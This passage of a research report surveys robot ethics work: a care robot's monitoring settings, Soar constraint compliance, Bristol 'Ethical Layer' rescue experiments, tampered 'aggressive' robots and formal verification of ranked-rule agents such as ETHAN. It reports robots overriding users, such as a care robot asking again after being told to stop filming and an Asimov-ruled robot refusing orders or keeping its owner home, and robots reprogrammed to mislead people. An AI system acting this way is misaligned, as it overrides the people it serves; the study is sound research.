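The groups disagreed about the other dilemma, in which Mr A, who has nearly fallen twice, lets the robot watch him in the bathroom but not while he undresses. When asked whether a robot should stop filming immediately when told to, the medical staff gave an average rating of 5.28 and the care workers 3.82. Kim and colleagues adopted the care workers' judgements because Dori would take over part of their job. They reduced the conflict by having the robot use the coordinates of the user's joints instead of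 stored pictures. If the user tells Dori to turn the camera off, it explains why monitoring is useful and asks again. If the user refuses a second time, Dori normally stops monitoring.

It is clear where these settings came from, which is often not true of a law's priority. But Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who care for older adults, so the older adults Dori would watch and remind had no say in the settings. The researchers also assumed that older adults and their families would have the same goals, although Mr K's refusal suggests a case where they might not. The researchers had not yet tried Dori in anyone's home and named this as future work.

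### Constraints that are hard to rank in advance

A marked danger and six commands leave little room for doubt about which rule applies. Wray and colleagues at the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor, Michigan, studied what an agent would need in order to follow laws, manners and moral rules outside such a setting. They call this *constraint compliance*. They contrast driving with Sudoku, where the player sees the whole puzzle and the rules are exact and never conflict. Driving is "messy" for five reasons:

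| Source of messiness | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Partial observability | Stay three seconds behind the car in front | No dial shows the gap, so the driver has to keep estimating it |
| Changing environments | Another car suddenly cuts in | The driver can't stop to think through every rule |
| Abstract or poorly defined constraints | "Use caution near pedestrians" | People differ over what counts as "caution" and "near" |
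| Unstated context | Do not pass on the right | The rule assumes a country where people drive on the right |
| Interactions and conflicts | Driving someone in dire medical distress | Saving the passenger may require breaking the speed limit |

To cope with this, an agent has to perform five steps:

1. *Internalise the constraint.* The agent translates an outside rule into concepts it already has.
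2. *Identify the context.* It works out which constraints are relevant to the present situation.
3. *Ground the constraint.* It connects the rule's terms to particular objects, such as the car directly ahead. It may first have to look or measure.
4. *Select.* It chooses what to do in light of both its goals and the constraints.
5. *Identify and mitigate conflicts.* It picks an option despite the conflict or searches for a new one.

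The designers of the Dong-A humanoid did the first three steps themselves. They turned "avoid danger" into a rule about a shape, assumed a single context, and tied danger to a mark the camera could match, so Soar only had to select. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but it leaves out most of what would make the robot useful in an unfamiliar house.

Following constraints can add options as well as remove them. In Sudoku, each rule only removes possible numbers from a square, but a driver who is unsure of the gap to the next car gains the option of checking it. Conflicts can also create options, as when a home robot offers a different food instead of obeying or refusing.

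Wray and colleagues argue that priorities fixed beforehand can't settle every conflict, and that an agent must sometimes knowingly break a constraint. In their example, a car cuts in front of a driver in heavy traffic, leaving too small a gap. Braking hard would restore the gap fastest, but maintaining speed and letting the gap grow slowly is probably better.

Ranked laws could produce the same behaviour as in this example. If a designer put "do not cause a collision" above "keep your distance", the driver would break the lower law until it was safe to follow it again. But the designer would have to think of both laws and foresee that they could conflict in this way. The argument against ranked laws is therefore strongest when a short list is written once for an open-ended environment. Asimov's ranking covers any conflict between his three laws, but only after someone has decided what counts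 as harm in the case at hand.

### A prototype in Soar

Wray and colleagues also started building a prototype that runs in Soar. They extended an existing agent that learns tasks from a human instructor to treat constraints as goals. A speed limit, for example, becomes the goal of driving below a certain speed. The agent then uses its ordinary planning to look for a way to meet all its goals. If it lacks information about a constraint, it favours actions that would provide that information.

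Soar preferences express how well each plan meets the constraints. In a medical emergency, the speed limit and the directive to preserve life can support different plans, and the conflicting preferences cause an impasse. The agent must resolve it with further knowledge, such as that life matters more than the speed limit. The agent still has a ranking, which it can apply when a conflict arises, and it can ask its instructor for knowledge it lacks.

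Soar already produces impasses, so using them to detect conflicts takes the designer almost no extra work. However, this method misses any contradiction that Soar bypasses by selecting an unranked third option.

Wray and colleagues call the prototype limited and preliminary, and they report no test of its compliance. They end with four open challenges. The first is learning during operation, because nobody can prepare an agent for every combination of contexts and constraints. The second is giving the agent a sense of what is familiar, new or surprising, and it's unclear whether that belongs in Soar itself or in the knowledge added to it. The third is anticipation from partial information. A driver slows down before a school crossing without waiting to see a child step out, and an agent needs some similar way to decide which possible violations deserve attention. The fourth is general knowledge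 of the world, which may matter as much as the algorithms, because an agent can't, for example, put life above the speed limit if it doesn't know that the passenger might die.

### DIARC and LIDA

Other cognitive architectures have handled refusal and moral choice differently. In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz used DIARC, an architecture for robots, to study how a robot should refuse an instruction. Dang and colleagues describe the program as accepting or rejecting a person's instruction based on categories of excuse. The Dong-A humanoid could refuse for only one reason and had only one sentence for doing so.

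Dang and colleagues preferred Soar because they considered DIARC too focused on language and interaction. They argued that ethical reasoning needs memories of facts and events, and the ability to learn from them, all of which Soar provides. Their robot's refusal depended on four fixed pairs of rules, so it didn't test this argument.

LIDA is a model of human cognition developed by Stan Franklin and his colleagues. According to the survey, Tamas Madl and Franklin proposed using it to restrict a robot's deliberate actions while the robot is running. More general principles, such as some of Kant's, would operate at a higher level, where the agent monitors its own thinking. The designer can start with an incomplete set of rules and expand it later. Their example was CareBot, a simulated home-care assistant. Wendell Wallach, Franklin and a colleague had earlier described how emotions could influence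 LIDA's decisions.

Tolmeijer and colleagues could not assign either LIDA proposal to a single ethical theory. They used the label "ambiguous" for anything that didn't fit their categories, including attempts to imitate human decision-making, so this is not necessarily a serious defect. The lack of a single theory does make the proposals harder to compare with ranked laws, where an observer can work out the correct choice from the list.

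### How researchers tested 48 machines

The thin evidence from Dong-A was typical of the field. Over half of the 48 ethical machines in the 2020 survey had no evaluation or only an informal one, in which the researchers worked through a few example scenarios or stated that the results looked reasonable. About half of the remaining machines had undergone some kind of test, and the researchers offered formal proofs for the other half. The survey found no evaluation of the second Dong-A agent.

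Tolmeijer and colleagues partly excuse this. A thermometer can show whether a thermostat works, but no similar instrument exists for moral behaviour, and in 2020 the field had no benchmarks and few data sets. Comparing a machine's decisions with public opinion risks copying the majority's mistakes. Experts in ethics disagree with one another, and the law doesn't cover most everyday questions, such as when a robot may lie. But Tolmeijer's team also notes that people largely agree about ordinary situations. A home robot will rarely face a true dilemma, so its designer could collect typical cases, ask people who know the work for the right answers, and count how often the robot gives them.

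Without settling any moral question, the Dong-A group could have shown its humanoid an X a hundred times, in different light and at different angles, and reported how often it refused to walk. On other measures, this first Dong-A robot did better than most of the machines in the survey. It processed its own camera images and speech, and its code was public. Only about a quarter of the surveyed machines used a real or simulated robot, only 27 percent processed their input automatically, and researchers rarely released their code.

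### Soar robots since 2025

Recent work has applied the same methods to a robot's manners. For the master's thesis *Social Navigation Using Soar*, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, Essabri (2025) simulated a robot that follows a person through an office. Chien Van Dang, first author on the Dong-A papers, had earlier helped build a Soar robot that followed people by choosing when to turn left, turn right or go straight. Essabri found that such direct control made the movement less fluid. In Essabri's system, Soar sets a maximum speed and a destination, and separate navigation software steers the robot.

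The speeds come from research on comfort. People tend to find a robot comfortable at 0.4 metres per second and often uncomfortable above 1 metre per second, which is about as fast as they like to walk. Soar's rules allow 1 metre per second when the person is more than 4 metres ahead, and 0.4 when the person is closer or the robot is near an intersection. The lower limit also applies in a crowd, defined as more than two people within 5 metres.

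These norms can conflict. If the person is far ahead in a crowd, one rule proposes hurrying and another proposes going slowly. Essabri used a Soar preference to rank going slowly above hurrying. With nine operators, he had to consider 36 pairs. In 29 of them the two operators could never apply at once, in four either operator could be chosen, and only three needed an order. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of operators, so a robot with 100 operators would have 4,950. Essabri acknowledges this limitation.

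He compared the Soar robot with two robots that had a fixed maximum speed, running each three times in every scenario.

| Robot | Keeping up with the person | Keeping to the speed norms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 0.4 m/s | Fell behind, especially on long routes | No violations |
| Fixed limit of 1 m/s | Usually stayed about 2.5 to 3.5 metres away | Too fast for over 60 percent of the time, except in a queue |
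| Soar chooses the limit | Usually stayed about 2.5 to 3.5 metres away | Too fast only briefly, while slowing down |

Soar got most of the benefit of both fixed speed limits. It also made the robot jerky, because the speed could jump from about 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second within one decision cycle, and people tend to dislike unpredictable movements. Essabri scored the robots against the same kind of speed norms he had written into Soar, so Soar was likely to score well. Nobody rated how comfortable the robot was to be near. Essabri had also labelled the corridors and intersections on the map in advance, much as the Dong-A group had labelled danger with an X.

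As of July 2026, Soar's *Publications* page lists papers from 2025 on teams of drones, underwater navigation, lane changes by automated cars and task assignment on a factory floor. Another 2025 paper uses language models to turn ordinary language into Soar rules, which could eventually spare designers from writing each law by hand. None of the titles from 2025 or 2026 mentions Asimov. The paper closest to this report's subject, by Jones, Wray and Laird in 2026, covers the requirements for resolving conflicts between constraints while an agent is operating.

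## Laboratory experiments with robots that predict harm

Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that simulated each available action and applied Asimov's laws to the predicted results before acting. The Soar humanoid in Busan, by contrast, refused to walk after its camera detected an X but could not predict what would happen if it walked.

### A simulator inside the robot's controller

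Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, added a "consequence engine" to an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. Every half second, the engine went through four steps:

1. *Generate.* It listed about 30 points the robot could drive to, on a grid covering one square metre.
2. *Simulate.* For each point, it simulated the next ten seconds for the robot and for any other robot nearby.
3. *Score.* It gave each predicted outcome a danger value for everyone involved.
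4. *Select.* It passed the values to the robot's ordinary controller, where they could override the action that the controller would otherwise have chosen.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 futures of ten seconds each. The later Ethical Layer works the same way, with fewer options and about one cycle per second.

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with an example in which a robot and a person are both near a hole. The scale runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a slow collision scores 4.

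| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and bumps into her, because every other action lets her fall. This rule ranks the First Law strictly above the Third. The Second Law does not apply because nobody gives the robot orders.

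### One robot heading for a hole

The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A second e-puck stood in for a person. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. Because the second e-puck swerved to avoid obstacles, the first robot could rescue it by getting in its way.

When the first robot was alone, it drove around the hole to its goal in every run. When the stand-in was present, the robot left its route, headed off the stand-in and then continued to its goal. This also worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't say how many runs there were.

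The simulator assumed that the stand-in would keep the same speed and direction, which was only approximately true. The resulting errors had little effect because the engine started again from newly measured positions every half second. The errors also shrank as the robot got closer to the stand-in.

### Two robots in danger

The researchers then added a second stand-in, with both at the same distance from the hole. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield gives the results of 33 runs:

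| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the runs where it rescued neither stand-in, the robot often had time to reach one of them. Winfield saw from the videos that it failed because of what he calls dithering. The robot started towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other, turned towards that one and lost the time it needed to reach either.

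The same half-second restart that had corrected the prediction errors caused this. The engine kept no record of its previous choice, and neither rescue scored clearly better than the other, so a tiny change in position could reverse the decision. The successes were partly luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. The engine therefore sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot was already on its way before the engine detected the other.

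Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two stand-ins because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason not to program whom to save, but a weaker one for letting the robot change its choice twice a second. A robot that picked a stand-in at random, and kept to that choice for as long as the rescue was possible and necessary, would favour neither and would probably have saved one of them in most of the 14 failed runs.

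### A formula for all three laws

Winfield (2015) explains in *Towards ethical robots* that the e-pucks were poorly suited to studying how robots interact with people. His colleague Dieter Vanderelst therefore rebuilt the whole system for NAO humanoids, which could also take spoken orders. Vanderelst and Winfield scored each option with a formula that covers all three laws.

The formula starts with a safety value for the person, *H*, and one for the robot, *R*. Each depends on the distance *d*, in metres, between the predicted final position and the dangerous table:

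safety = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10 × (*d* − 0.25))).

The value is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres, 0.75 at 36 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other constants gave similar results.

The third quantity, *O*, is 1 if the robot carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one and 0 if there is no order. The desirability of an option is then:

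- *R* + 0.75 × *O*, if *H* is above 0.75
- *H*, if *H* is 0.75 or less.

The value 0.75 serves as both a threshold for human safety and a weight for obedience. The weight puts orders above self-preservation, because obeying instead of disobeying raises the score by 1.5, while the robot's own safety can change it by at most 1. The robot will therefore walk into danger if ordered to, as long as the person is safe either way.

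The threshold is meant to put human safety above orders. If the robot obeys and the person reaches the dangerous table, the option scores 0.08. If the robot disobeys and stops her, but ends up half a metre from the table, the score is 0.92 − 0.75, or 0.17, so the robot disobeys.

However, under this ranking the robot sometimes obeys an order that endangers the person. If it can stop her only by standing 30 centimetres from the danger, its own safety value is 0.62 and the rescue scores −0.13. Obeying the order and letting her reach the table scores 0.08, so the robot lets her go. The robot also obeys if its only options are to obey and leave her 25 centimetres from the danger, or to disobey and keep her well away from it. Obeying scores 0.5, while disobeying scores at most 0.25 when it brings her safety value above 0.75.

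The formula in an earlier version, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), didn't have these gaps. It used *H* + *R* if there was no order and the person was safe, and *H* alone in every other case, so an option that kept the person safe always scored higher than one that didn't. Orders had no score of their own and instead replaced the robot's current goal. If every option was equally safe for the person, the Ethical Layer did not intervene.

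The two versions also differ on when the layer should intervene. In the 2017 paper, it intervenes only if the best option scores at least 0.2 higher than the second best. Taken literally, this rule would block many rescues, because neighbouring points on the person's path have nearly equal scores. The 2016 version compares the best option with the worst, which fits the robot's reported behaviour better.

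### Four experiments with humanoids

One NAO robot had the Ethical Layer, and another stood in for the human. Vanderelst and Winfield used the same program in every experiment and changed only the robots' goals, the order given, and which of the two tables, A or B, was dangerous.

| Experiment | Dangerous table | Stand-in | Order | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, the robot's initial goal | Stood still | None | Went to A |
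| 2 | B, the robot's initial goal | Stood still | Go to B | Went to B |
| 3 | A | Walked towards A | None | Stopped the stand-in, then went to B |
| 4 | A | Walked towards A | Go to B | Stopped the stand-in, then went to B |

The first experiment tested self-preservation, and the second tested whether an order would override it. In the third, protecting the stand-in conflicted with the robot's own safety, because the robot had to approach the dangerous table to block the way. It ended up closer to the table than the stand-in did. In the fourth, which the opening section describes in detail, protecting the stand-in conflicted with an order.

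The 2016 version adds a check in which the stand-in again walked to A, but A was now safe and B was dangerous. The robot let the stand-in pass and went to B as ordered, so it did not simply block anyone who moved.

Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five runs of each experiment, and the robot behaved as the laws required. Five successes show that the program can produce the right behaviour, but five runs are too few to estimate well how often it fails. A robot that failed 45 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

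The 2016 version also includes a test in which two stand-ins walk to separate tables, both dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield thought a reasonable robot would first save the one closest to danger and then try to save the other. Their robot unexpectedly saved the slower one, which was farther from danger.

The scoring helps explain why the robot favoured the slower stand-in. The robot added up the two stand-ins' safety values and looked for the single action with the highest total. Suppose it could stop the slower one a metre from danger, for a value of almost 1, or the faster one at half a metre, for 0.92. If the other stand-in reached the danger in both cases, saving the slower one would score higher. The score didn't account for urgency, and the robot didn't consider sequences of actions, such as stopping the faster one and then going back for the slower one. In ten further runs, the researchers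 set both speeds to the same value, and the robot still went for whichever stand-in happened to move more slowly.

Four experiments had confirmed the order of the laws without revealing this behaviour. The researchers discovered it only when they added a second person, a situation any household robot would face. They concluded that such programs need formal verification.

### Prediction with robots in place of people

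The experiments show that a robot can simulate its options and act on the results in time to prevent harm, at least at very low speeds. The NAO stand-in walked at about 3 centimetres per second and the rescuer at about 8. The stand-in moved 3 centimetres between updates of the Ethical Layer, whereas a person walking at 1 metre per second would move a metre. A robot walking at 8 centimetres per second could intercept her only if it was already close to her path.

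In the 2014 trials, the robots also relied on an external tracking system to locate them, a laptop to run the simulator, and researchers to enter the position of the hole in advance. If someone had moved an obstacle into the arena, the simulation would not have included it.

The most important simplification was using a robot in place of a human. The NAO rescuer predicted that this stand-in would walk in a straight line and stop within half a metre of another robot. Both predictions were reliable because the researchers had programmed the stand-in to behave that way. A real person might walk around a 60-centimetre-tall robot, step over its arm or ask it to move. The experiments therefore test whether good predictions lead to the right action, but they do not test whether a robot can predict what people will do.

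In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), who were master's students at the University of Bergen in Norway, rebuilt the Ethical Layer in a simulated world of 15 by 15 squares, some of which contained lava. They made prediction harder by not giving the robot the simulated human's destination. It could use only the direction the human was facing and the distance to the nearest lava.

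The robot could intercept the human before they reached the lava, but it also raised false alarms. In one test, it tried to block a human whose route passed close to the lava without touching it. The designers could reduce false alarms by shortening the distance at which the robot assumed danger, but it might then react too late.

Blocking a safe person doesn't break any of Asimov's laws, because none of them protects a person's freedom to go where she likes. Alvarez and colleagues point out that a robot could obey the First Law by never letting its owner leave the house. The Second Law would not help her if she ordered the robot to step aside, because the robot would predict that obeying would put her in danger, and the First Law takes priority. A robot that wrongly predicts harm would therefore refuse the orders that could correct its mistake.

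A designer could count lost freedom as a harm, but people disagree about when help becomes interference. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that users would then have to specify parts of the laws themselves, making the laws much less simple. They also ask whether a robot that tries to save someone and fails has broken the First Law. The Bristol program evaluates predicted outcomes, so it doesn't settle this question, which arose in practice in the runs with two stand-ins.

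### Ranked comparisons and a black box

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield, describes a new version of the Ethical Layer with three changes to its design. The researchers tested it on real robots, again with one standing in for a human.

First, the layer now generates rescue options itself. The e-puck considered every point on a grid, which is impossible for a robot with many possible actions. The new layer begins with the tasks the ordinary controller proposes. If all of them leave the person in danger, a planner adds three points on her predicted path. One is the earliest point the robot can reach before she does, and the other two are farther along. This method is efficient, but it works only for dangers the robot can prevent by standing in the person's way, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge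 that it doesn't generalise well.

Second, the layer now compares options law by law, in order, instead of combining everything into one score. Obeying a command can therefore no longer make up for danger to a person, as it could in the 2017 formula. The researchers made this change because a single number is hard for people to interpret and makes it harder to prove things about the program.

They also added two rules below Asimov's three to choose between rescue options that rank equally under those laws. If the person is far from danger, the robot prefers the point where it will wait longest for her, which leaves room for prediction errors. If she is close to danger, it prefers the shortest walk, because a humanoid may fall on the way. Both rules concern the chance that a rescue will succeed, which the earlier formulas left out.

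Third, the new layer logs the situation, the options and the decision. The researchers call this log an ethical black box, after the flight recorders in aircraft. If a robot blocked someone for no apparent reason, an investigator could use the log to find out whether the robot had misjudged the person's destination or wrongly classed a safe place as dangerous.

### Competitive and aggressive robots

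In a 2018 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a robot that can predict how to help someone can also predict how to hurt her. They used a simple game with two NAO robots, in which one of two buttons on the floor earned a reward and the other a penalty. The robot with the Ethical Layer had information about which button was which, and the robot standing in for the human did not.

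With its original scoring, the robot helped the stand-in by pointing to the winning button if the stand-in walked towards the losing one, and otherwise it did nothing. The researchers then changed one line of the program, in the step that determines whose outcome counts and how. One change made the robot competitive, so it went to the winning button itself and ignored the stand-in. Another made it aggressive, so it pointed to the losing button whenever the stand-in was about to win, although this gained it nothing. The researchers show three runs for each combination of robot type and first choice by the stand-in.

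The researchers call the result "hardly surprising", since the same predictions serve all three purposes. The experiment doesn't show that a real person would be as easy to mislead, because they had programmed the stand-in to follow the robot's advice. But a useful assistant would need people to trust it, and an attacker could exploit that trust.

Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A manufacturer could secretly program a robot to exploit its customers, a user or technician could choose harmful settings, and hackers could alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They recommend ethical rules that users can't adjust, and discuss encryption and a check against a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would switch off its ethical rules and run as an ordinary machine. That would stop an attacker from using altered rules, but it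 would also remove the robot's protection against harm through inaction.

In recommending against adjustable rules, they reversed part of their 2016 case for a separate Ethical Layer. They had listed adaptability among its advantages because different users might want different settings. A separate layer is easier to inspect and replace, which helps attackers as much as engineers.

The strength of this argument depends on what an attacker could do without the ethical rules. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can also attack cars that lack such rules, but they argue that turning those cars into weapons is much harder. A few rules control an ethical robot's behaviour, and the robot already contains a model of what harms people. But someone who can rewrite those rules may also be able to rewrite the steering software, and could then drive a car into a crowd without using any model of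 harm. The argument is stronger for a home assistant, whose most damaging ability might be giving persuasive bad advice.

Leaving the rules out also carries a risk, because a robot without a First Law would let someone walk into a hole. In 2009, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen asked whether people have a moral duty to try to build ethical robots. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes their answer as a qualified yes. Vanderelst and Winfield nevertheless concluded that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about building ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. In a Robohub article about their paper, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

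In 2025, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were in use outside laboratories and that none seemed likely to be for some years. He considers the ethics of the people who design and use robots a much more pressing concern.

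## Formal verification of agents that follow ranked rules

Vanderelst and Winfield's robot behaved correctly in four experiments, but in a test with a second person it saved whoever walked more slowly. Researchers use formal verification to find such unexpected behavior in advance, by trying to prove that a program has a stated property in every case its designers describe. One technique, *model checking*, searches all of a program's possible runs for one that breaks the property. Researchers have applied it to several ethical agents.

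### Checking every case

The designer wants to be sure that the agent never picks a task when a better-ranked one is available. Suppose each task is labelled with the laws it would break. A task can break any combination of three laws, including none, so there are eight possible labels. This gives 64 cases for a choice between two tasks and 512 for three.

Now suppose a programmer mistakenly makes the agent pick the task that breaks the fewest laws and use the ranking only to settle ties. The program fails only when one task breaks the First Law alone and the other breaks both the Second and the Third, because it then picks the task that harms a person. This happens in 2 of the 64 cases, since either task can be the harmful one. A tester who tried ten cases at random would have about a 73 percent chance of missing the mistake. A model checker would find it and report a failing case as a *counterexample*.

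Real programs receive input repeatedly, so the checker has to explore whole runs. It starts the program, supplies one possible input and lets the program continue. When the run ends or reaches a state the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last input and tries a different one. The designer states the property in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always" and "eventually".

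### Asimov's laws in a BDI agent

Bremner and colleagues used model checking on the part of their Ethical Layer that compares simulated outcomes and chooses a task. They wrote this part as a BDI agent, a program organised around explicit beliefs (information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). Few roboticists know the specialised languages for such agents, so the group built BDIPython, a library for Python, which is common in robotics.

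The agent has one belief for each available task. A rule selects the best task and adds the belief that this is the current task, and the robot's controller then carries it out. To find the best task, the agent compares tasks in pairs:

1. It prefers the task that keeps the human farther from danger.
2. If the tasks tie on that, it prefers the one that brings the robot closer to the place it was ordered to go.
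3. If they still tie, it prefers the one that keeps the robot farther from danger.
4. If they tie on all three, it uses the two extra rules about waiting time and walking distance.

Each of the first three comparisons has a fixed threshold. In most of the experiments, two tasks counted as equally safe for the human if both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object.

Ranked comparisons also suit model checking better than a single score does. A score can take so many values that the search may never end, whereas a comparison has only three results: the first task is better, the second is better, or they tie. With three laws, that gives 27 combinations for two tasks. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27³, or 19,683, combinations, not counting walking distance and waiting time.

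Bremner and colleagues had the model checker AJPF supply these results in every combination. They checked one property for each law:

- *First Law.* The agent never picks a task that puts the human in significant danger if the other task is safer for the human.
- *Second Law.* If the agent picks the task that is worse for carrying out the order, the other task would put the human in more danger.
- *Third Law.* If the agent picks the task that is more dangerous for the robot, the other task would be worse for the human or for the order.

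| Tasks | Assumptions about the comparisons | States searched | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No cycles to exclude | 1,192 | All three properties held, after 43 to 52 seconds each |
| 3 | None | Unknown | The group stopped the search after a week |
| 3 | No cycles | 1,708,076 | All three properties held, after 64 to 76 hours each |

The group discovered the cycles in the table when it tried to prove a fourth property, that the agent eventually picks some task. The checker quickly found a counterexample by supplying comparisons that formed a cycle. Every task then loses to another, so BDIPython selects none, which would be a serious failure if someone were walking towards danger.

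The group concluded that the checker had produced comparisons that could not come from real distances. They restricted it to comparisons without cycles and proved the fourth property in about three days. The restriction is reasonable for this robot because fixed thresholds don't cause cycles. It would be unsafe if a later engineer made the robot ignore small *differences* in danger, as in Tversky's example. An exact tie on every measure would also leave the agent without a best task, and the group assumed that such ties don't occur. Bremner and colleagues mention a method for detecting when a robot in operation violates the assumptions behind a proof.

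They argue that checking three tasks is enough because the robot's planner adds three rescue points. In the experiments, however, the robot chose among five options, those three points and two tasks from its ordinary controller. Each of the three laws' properties concerns only a pair of tasks, so they may well hold for five, but the search did not cover that many.

### Proofs about a copy of the program

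Software translated the robot's BDIPython rules into a model that AJPF could run, so the proof applies to that model rather than directly to the Python code. This still linked the proof to the robot's code more closely than the group's earlier work had. For *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, the group had rewritten the e-puck's consequence engine in special-purpose languages and checked it on a grid of 5 by 5 squares. They also converted this version for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. According to Bremner and colleagues, PRISM's figures were very different from those in the robot experiments.

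The main result of that earlier work, as Dennis (2023) states it in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, is that if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, the human doesn't fall into the hole. The proof does not establish that a safe path exists.

### ETHAN and the aircraft with no good options

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) introduced ETHAN, a prototype agent for uncrewed aircraft. ETHAN normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, and its designers assume that those plans are ethical. If it has no such plan, or its plan isn't working, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

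The general order of these concerns ranks harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The designers turn this order into specific concerns for each phase of flight, such as "do not collide with airport hardware" while the aircraft lines up for take-off. The specific ranks don't always follow the general order. In two of the three scenarios in the 2013 paper, damage to the aircraft ranks as less serious than damage to equipment on the ground.

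In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three plans, and higher numbers mean more serious violations:

| Plan | Concerns at risk | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) | 6 |
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) | 10 |
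| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) | 7 |

ETHAN compares the most serious violations first, which rules out landing in the field with people. The other two plans both endanger infrastructure, so ETHAN compares their other violations. Landing in the field with power lines also endangers objects on the ground, so ETHAN lands on the road. If two plans differed only in how many concerns of the same rank they violated, ETHAN would choose the plan that violated fewer.

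The last column, which is not part of ETHAN, shows the totals a program would get if it used the ranks as weights and added them up. Such a program would also choose the road, but if the road were blocked, it would land among the people, because 7 is less than 10, while ETHAN would choose the power lines. Weights that rose much more steeply with rank would give the same answer as ETHAN, but a designer would have to work them out, which ETHAN doesn't require.

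ETHAN's method is also crude because it records only that a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or serious the violation would be. A field with one person in a far corner gets the same label as a field with a crowd. If the planner labelled even remote risks, ETHAN would also have strict ranking's usual problem with small risks.

### What the researchers proved about ETHAN

For the 2013 prototype, Dennis and colleagues checked a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. ETHAN turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft matches the turn. The planner then offers a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. The left turn breaks only the rule about turning right. Returning to base risks a collision with another aircraft. The emergency landing carries the same risk, also risks hitting something on the ground, and breaks the low-flying rule.

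AJPF checked every combination of plans succeeding and failing, with the intruder free to appear or disappear at any time. The group proved four properties, one for each concern. Together, they mean that ETHAN chooses a plan that violates a concern only if every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These four properties do not establish that ETHAN always makes the most ethical choice. An agent that chose the emergency landing over returning to base would also satisfy them, because both plans risk the most serious violation, a collision with an aircraft. The group notes that further properties of a similar kind can establish this.

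Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) developed the method further in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. Dennis describes three ways they varied the aircraft's circumstances. They gave unnamed plans every combination of violations, varied which of a fixed set of plans was available, and varied which plans succeeded. By varying which plans were available, for example, they checked that the aircraft would land on a road only if no empty field was available.

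Dennis and Fisher test whether a program follows its ranking by trying every combination of violations. To test whether the ranking itself is sensible, they use a scenario with an agreed answer, such as the empty field. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet shows how to express a rule for ordering conflicting moral rules as formal properties that an agent's behaviour can satisfy or violate.

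### What a proof does not cover

The 2016 paper claims that ETHAN chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In a talk on the same approach, Fisher (2015) said that verifying such an agent covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

The beliefs can be wrong. In some of Bremner and colleagues' experiments, the simulation misjudged how long the robots would take to move, and the rescuer approached from the side instead of waiting on the human's path. The rescue still worked, but the proof would have held even if the rescue had failed. The proof also doesn't cover the danger threshold, because the checker supplied the results of the distance comparisons without using the distances themselves. If someone had mistyped the threshold as 0.15 metres instead of 1.5, every property would still have held.

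A program can also correctly follow a wrong ranking. In another ETHAN scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and it can turn left into runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a crewed aircraft. According to the 2013 paper, ETHAN turns left. However, the paper's program listing has the four ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake. An agent with those ranks would continue towards the crewed aircraft, and it would still pass a check that it followed its ranking.

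Asking people to approve the rules doesn't reliably catch such errors. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that had to evacuate people during a fire while following the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. In the dark, people could see their way out only with the lights on, so the lights were a bad means to a good end and the system ruled out the evacuation. Each entry in the model looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. They tried to verify, among other properties, that the home always evacuates people during a fire, whatever the time of day.

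Values can also change with the situation. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues therefore propose giving the ethical program a logical description of its current context.

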